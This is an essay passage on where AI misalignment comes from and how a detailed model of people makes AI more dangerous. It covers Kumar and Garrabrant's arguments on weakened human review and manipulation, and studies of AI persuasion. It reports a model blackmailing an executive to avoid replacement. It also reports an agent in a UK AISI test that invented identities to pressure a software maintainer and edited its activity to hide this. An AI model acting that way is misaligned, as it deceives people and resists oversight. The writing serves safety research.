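The danger in the copying argument could come from what people say about machines or from human nature. A model might blackmail an executive because computers in films resist being switched off, or because people in novels and court reports do desperate things when someone threatens their position. In the second case, the model would have learned hostility from humans even if nobody had ever written about a dangerous AI.

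Researchers can roughly estimate how much a model's misaligned choices depend on stories about machines by removing most text about AI from its training data. In Tice and colleagues' models, before post-training, this reduced misaligned choices by nearly a third on one set of questions and nearly half on the other. Some of the remaining misaligned choices must have been guesses, since a model trained on almost no text about AI has little basis for choosing an answer. Others may have come from what the models had learned about people, who also hide their mistakes, cling to power and promote their favourites.

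The blackmail experiment also mixes the two sources. A model can learn about blackmail, and about an unfaithful husband's fear of exposure, from stories about people alone. Stories about machines may add the expectation that an AI would mind being replaced. Researchers could separate the two influences by running the same scenario with a human employee who learns that he will lose his job at five o'clock, and having the model decide what he does. If the employee turned to blackmail as often as the AI did, stories about machines would not be needed to explain the result.

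Emergent misalignment also seems to draw on both human characters and stories about AI. A programmer who sabotages a customer's code is a human type, recognisable without any fiction about machines. But when the model also writes that AI should enslave people, it is repeating a line from that fiction. The malice may come from human characters, while the stories about AI influence how the model expresses it.

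Other evidence also suggests that human characters shape how a model plays the Assistant. Marks and colleagues report that Claude sometimes writes of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and that a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Researchers have also found patterns of activity inside models for traits such as secrecy and flattery. These patterns are strong when a model reads about people who show the trait, and strengthening them makes the Assistant show it too. A model apparently plays the Assistant using many of the same internal processes it uses to understand a deceitful person in a story.

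Human nature therefore seems to be at least as important a source of hostile roles as science fiction, although nobody has measured the two separately in a large model. This gives some support to people who worry about what an AI might learn from the record of human conduct, but the danger differs from the one in the popular story, because a model can learn how the perpetrators of a massacre spoke and what excuses they made without being appalled by the massacre. It also learns from the same history about people who hid their neighbours from the killers, and training influences which group it will resemble.

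Developers could hardly remove human cruelty from the training data, because a model needs to know about fraud to warn someone about a con man, and about war to explain history well. Most people read about murderers without becoming murderers, partly because someone has taught them why murder is wrong. Claude improved after training on answers that gave ethical reasons, which suggests that teaching a language model why something is wrong can work similarly, at least in situations close enough to those in its training.

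## How a detailed model of people makes an AI more dangerous whatever its motive

Developers who try to teach a model right from wrong must judge from its behaviour whether they have succeeded. This gets harder as the model learns what they approve of, because a model with bad aims may then give the same reassuring answers as one with good aims. The problem is the same whether the bad aims came from a moral verdict, a fear of attack, a villain in a novel or a badly chosen reward.

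In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant collected several reasons of this kind to be wary of AI that learns about people. Kumar worked at the AI company DeepMind, and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work. They wanted more research on making such a system safe without human models, but did not claim that their arguments settled the matter.

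### Why human judgement becomes a weaker check

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine asking an AI to design a mass transit system for a new city. The developers aren't certain that the AI is safe, so they first run it in isolation on invented cities. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and figures. The developers must then decide whether to let it design the real system.

How dangerous a detailed model of people makes an AI depends partly on whether the AI has learned what people approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it, such as reading a plan for an hour and then approving it. An AI with a model of human approval can produce designs that pass these procedures, and some of those will be bad designs that look good. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less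 reliable once someone aims at it. For example, if a pupil prepares for a chemistry exam by studying only past papers, her score mostly reflects how good she is at exams rather than how much chemistry she knows.

Suppose half of all designs are good, and that good ones look good to reviewers 90% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time. The probability that a design which looks good really is good is

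(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90.

If the AI has learned what reviewers like, and its bad designs look good 80% of the time, the probability falls to

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

The reviewers have been just as careful, but their approval now tells them almost nothing, since half the designs were good to begin with.

A detailed model of people might also help the AI produce better designs, since the AI would know, for example, that passengers hate changing trains in the rain. If 80% of its designs were good, a design that looked good in review would have an 82% chance of being good. To bring that chance back to 90%, the AI would need to produce good designs about 89% of the time. The review would then add only about one percentage point, so people would be relying almost entirely on the AI.

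Avoiding human models doesn't completely remove the problem. When a design fails the review, the developers will probably change the AI and try again, which favours versions that happen to fool them. Suppose nine in ten versions are of the first kind, whose designs pass half the time, and one in ten is of the second kind, whose designs pass 85% of the time. If the developers keep only versions that pass on five invented cities in a row, about 61% of them will be of the second kind. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that uses a human model, because developers retry far less often than such a system searches for a design that people will like.

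Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three checks each catch a bad design 60% of the time, and their failures are independent, at least one will catch it about 94% of the time. If all three miss the same designs, the figure stays at 60%. Three people who find the same arguments convincing are more likely to miss the same designs. A computer simulation of passenger journeys would be a more independent check, but there is no comparable test of whether an AI has given someone good advice about her marriage.

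### From predicting people to manipulating them

Kumar and Garrabrant also write that human modelling "is very close to human manipulation in design space." Suppose a system can estimate the probability that a manager will agree to a request, given the message *m* that she receives. Its developers can turn it into a crude manipulator by adding one instruction, to send whichever message has the highest

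*P*(she agrees | *m*).

The system does not need to know anything more about the manager. A message that works because she is tired and wants to go home satisfies the instruction just as well as one that works because it is true.

The claim sounds less plausible for simpler predictors. A program trained to predict which burglaries detectives will solve could identify the one they are least likely to solve, but it couldn't commit the burglary. A language model that talks to people can predict how they will respond to a message and also send it.

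An AI that predicts people won't necessarily start manipulating them. The more serious problem is that overseers may be unable to tell whether it has. Suppose researchers could see only roughly what subject an AI was reasoning about. If an AI built to do physics began reasoning about its operators, they would know that something was wrong. But an AI that works with people has to reason about them all day, so its overseers would need to tell whether it was working out how to explain something to a customer or how to mislead her, which is much harder.

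### When the goal itself refers to people

Knowledge of people can also make an ordinary programming mistake worse. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine that developers intend to give an AI a limited task but accidentally build one that pursues some objective without limit. They would prefer that objective to be abstract, such as solving puzzles, even though an AI that covered the planet with puzzle-solving computers would probably kill everyone. If the objective were instead human happiness, and a programmer had put a minus sign in the wrong place, the AI would have a reason to keep people alive and make them suffer.

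OpenAI had a harmless accident of this kind in 2019, while training its language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what the raters liked least. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same error reversed a second term in the calculation, so the writing stayed fluent. OpenAI had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The same error in a program that plays Go would only have trained it to lose.

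An AI with an abstract goal would not necessarily be safer overall. If it knew that people fear pain, it could threaten to torture them to get more computers, and it would have no compassion to stop it, whereas an AI with a faulty version of human values might still have some. Kumar and Garrabrant make the narrower claim that, however likely a catastrophe is, the very worst outcomes are more likely when the system has learned about human preferences, because causing those outcomes requires knowing what people can't bear.

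Even if developers encode human values correctly, an AI that cares about people gives its opponents a way to put pressure on it, just as a kidnapper can get money from a father because he loves his daughter. A rival AI or a hostile government might threaten to harm people unless the first AI complied. Kumar and Garrabrant list this among the risks from bugs, with poor security as the weakness. That classification seems strange, since anyone who cares about anything is open to threats. But the AI's goal still matters to bystanders, because someone blackmailing an AI that wants only paperclips would threaten the paperclips rather than people.

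### Simulated people

Two further arguments depend on a stronger assumption, that an AI modeling people in enough detail may create something like a person. To predict what a frightened man will do, it might simulate him in such detail that the simulation feels fear. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". An AI could commit it on a huge scale without anyone noticing, for example by testing a threat on a million simulated victims to find the most effective wording.

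A simulated person might also behave as an agent. People make plans, so a system that predicts them well may need a part that searches for plans, and this part could come to pursue its own aims. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models make this only slightly more likely.

The strength of either argument depends on how much detail good predictions require. Centaur predicted choices in psychology experiments better than specialised theories did, and its critics think it did this using statistical patterns in people's answers. If they are right, a system can predict people quite well without containing anything that resembles a person. That would make simulated suffering less of a concern, but it wouldn't weaken the arguments about human checks and manipulation, which require only accurate predictions.

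### Why human models are hard to avoid

Kumar and Garrabrant devote much of their essay to the difficulties with their own proposal. The most basic is that people want AI to do things for people. Suppose a household robot could carry out an order in a million ways, only one of which would satisfy its owner. Even if each yes-or-no fact about what she wants rules out half of the possibilities, the robot needs about 20 such facts to find the right one. It could get them from a very long set of instructions, but people usually leave out something they care about. Researchers turned to systems that learn preferences, such as Russell's, partly to avoid this problem. To fill the gaps itself, a robot would need to know a lot about its owner.

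Tasks that seem unrelated to people can also reveal something about them. A transit system has to suit people's bodies and working hours. A collection of puzzles contains clues about who wrote them and what those people found difficult. Even a rule against side effects has to specify which effects matter. An AI will disturb trillions of air molecules whatever it does, so the rule has to exclude those disturbances but include a broken vase, because people care about vases.

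Oversight adds to what an AI learns about people. Developers could train an AI to do physics by checking only whether its predictions match experiments. It would learn little about the developers, but it might reach its answers by strange methods that nobody had examined. If the developers also read its reasoning and reward the parts they approve of, they gain more influence over how it thinks but teach it what they look for. This feedback might supply most of what a physics system knows about people, while adding almost nothing to what a system that writes advertisements already knows.

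Developers therefore have to choose between a system whose reasoning nobody has guided and one that has learned about the people guiding it, and it isn't obvious which is riskier. Anyone who expects people to become good at inspecting AI reasoning should probably prefer the second, because inspection could then catch attempts at deception. If inspection is likely to fail, there is more reason to want a system that knows too little about people to deceive them.

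### Limiting what an AI learns about people

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested steering research away from systems that learn to model people by default. They thought an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to learn to do so than one trained on human text and video. Developers have since trained their leading systems on enormous quantities of human text, so the proposal came too late for those systems. A company that stopped using human text now would also have to compete with others whose assistants understood their customers.

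Developers could limit a small part of what a model knows about people by filtering its training data. They could remove accounts of how they test their models, what evaluators look for and how monitoring works. The model would then know less about the people checking it, but would still understand a customer's complaint. Developers couldn't remove people from the data the way Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI, because people wrote nearly all the documents and appear in most of them.

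The filter would work best for a model that cannot search the web. An agent with a browser can look up how its evaluators work, and models can also infer a good deal about a person from a few of her comments. Post-training would teach the model about its developers' tastes anyway. The filter might still make deception slower or easier to notice, since an agent that had to look up its evaluators would leave a record of the search.

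Narrow scientific AI is closer to what Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins and needs no information about people. Developers could build more systems like it for chemistry or engineering, and be slower to build AI for sales and marketing. The arguments about manipulation would hardly apply to the scientific systems at present. But if one became powerful enough to seek more resources, it would have a reason to learn about whoever controlled them, and a very capable one might learn quickly. Scientific AI also couldn't do most of the work companies now buy language models for, so it wouldn't replace them.

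The proposal's advice about checks may be its most useful part today. Even if an AI knows a lot about people, developers can keep some tests out of its training and never reward it for passing them. They can also prefer tests that don't depend on anyone's opinion. These precautions matter more if AI is already good at persuading people, and researchers have now tested this on a large scale.

### AI against debate champions and professional fundraisers

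*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

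The human experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group consisted of the best performers from an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

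| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

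In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a professional canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Groups of persuaders that made more claims changed people's minds more.

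This is weaker evidence for the popular worry than the headline result suggests. The researchers had told the AI to argue with facts, and it apparently won by supplying many of them. There was no sign that it had found each person's hidden weakness. It probably needed some understanding of people to choose facts that would impress them, but the experiment didn't measure how much that understanding helped.

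The findings about accuracy are more directly relevant to the human check. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were barely more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). This resembles the case in the transit example where bad designs look good nearly as often as good ones do. But the participants were members of the public who had no time to check the claims, and a professional auditor could look them up.

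Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no more generous than the others when they received a new £1 about four and a half months later. This fading matters less if an AI needs someone's agreement only once, for example to approve a payment. The experiments also tested paid volunteers only in text conversations with strangers, so an AI might have less success when competing with a colleague whom the person already trusts.

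### How much personal information adds

If an AI's influence came mainly from knowing a particular person, giving it facts about her should make it much more persuasive. Experiments testing this have had mixed results. In studies with 1,788 participants, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than other messages did. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) gave GPT-4 information about each reader and found no measurable advantage over generic political messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages.

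The best-known evidence that tailoring arguments to a person makes them more persuasive now looks less certain. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people each had a short online debate with a person or GPT-4. Some opponents knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Participants who faced GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than those who faced a person without it. That figure combines the effect of the information with the effect of debating an AI.

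The original article directly compared GPT-4 with and without the information and reported a significant difference, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) says that this was a calculation error. The information raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The true effect could therefore be large or zero.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain. It tried three ways of tailoring the conversation to each person, using their initial opinion, their own explanation of it, and in some cases nine further facts such as age and party. Tailoring moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence moved opinions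 about 2.3 points more than just telling it to be persuasive.

A mistaken model of people may reduce an AI's influence, because wrong information about a person can be worse than none. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals in which messages tailored to the wrong kind of reader did worse than generic ones. Correctly tailored messages raised more money than generic ones in only one of the studies.

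These trials probably underestimate what an AI with a detailed model of people could do. Most gave the AI only a few facts about each person, which are much less informative than a long interview, as the work on simulating individuals showed. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, also accept that later models might benefit more from personal information than GPT-4 did. In a conversation, an AI that starts with no information about someone can learn about her from her replies, which reduces the difference between the two conditions.

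Political opinions may also be the wrong test of how much personal information helps an AI influence someone. The trials are good evidence that a little of it adds little to a political argument, since knowing that a woman is 54 and votes Labour doesn't suggest many new arguments about rail policy. But knowing that she approves invoices on Friday afternoons, and that her director is travelling, could be very useful to a fraudster. The trials are much weaker evidence about an AI that has read her email for a year and wants her to do one particular thing.

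### False identities in a security test

In the summer of 2026, an AI agent tried to pressure a real person into approving harmful code during an evaluation of agents' hacking skills by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent researched the maintainers of a public software project and invented several identities to press one of them to accept its code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

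Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI thinks it acted this way to complete its task, so its knowledge of people served that task. The report describes no grievance against the people the agent targeted. In 10 of the 122 test runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, largely in one sustained effort by a single agent.

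The conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the problem without going beyond the intended task, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Investigators don't yet know how far the agent understood it was dealing with real people, and they found no resulting harm.

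The attempt shows that an agent can use what it learns about people to try to influence them, but not that the agent is good at influencing them. It failed against a careful reviewer, although AISI warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. One member of the public who suspected the code could check it without relying on what anyone said about it, by opening it in an isolated environment where it could do no damage.
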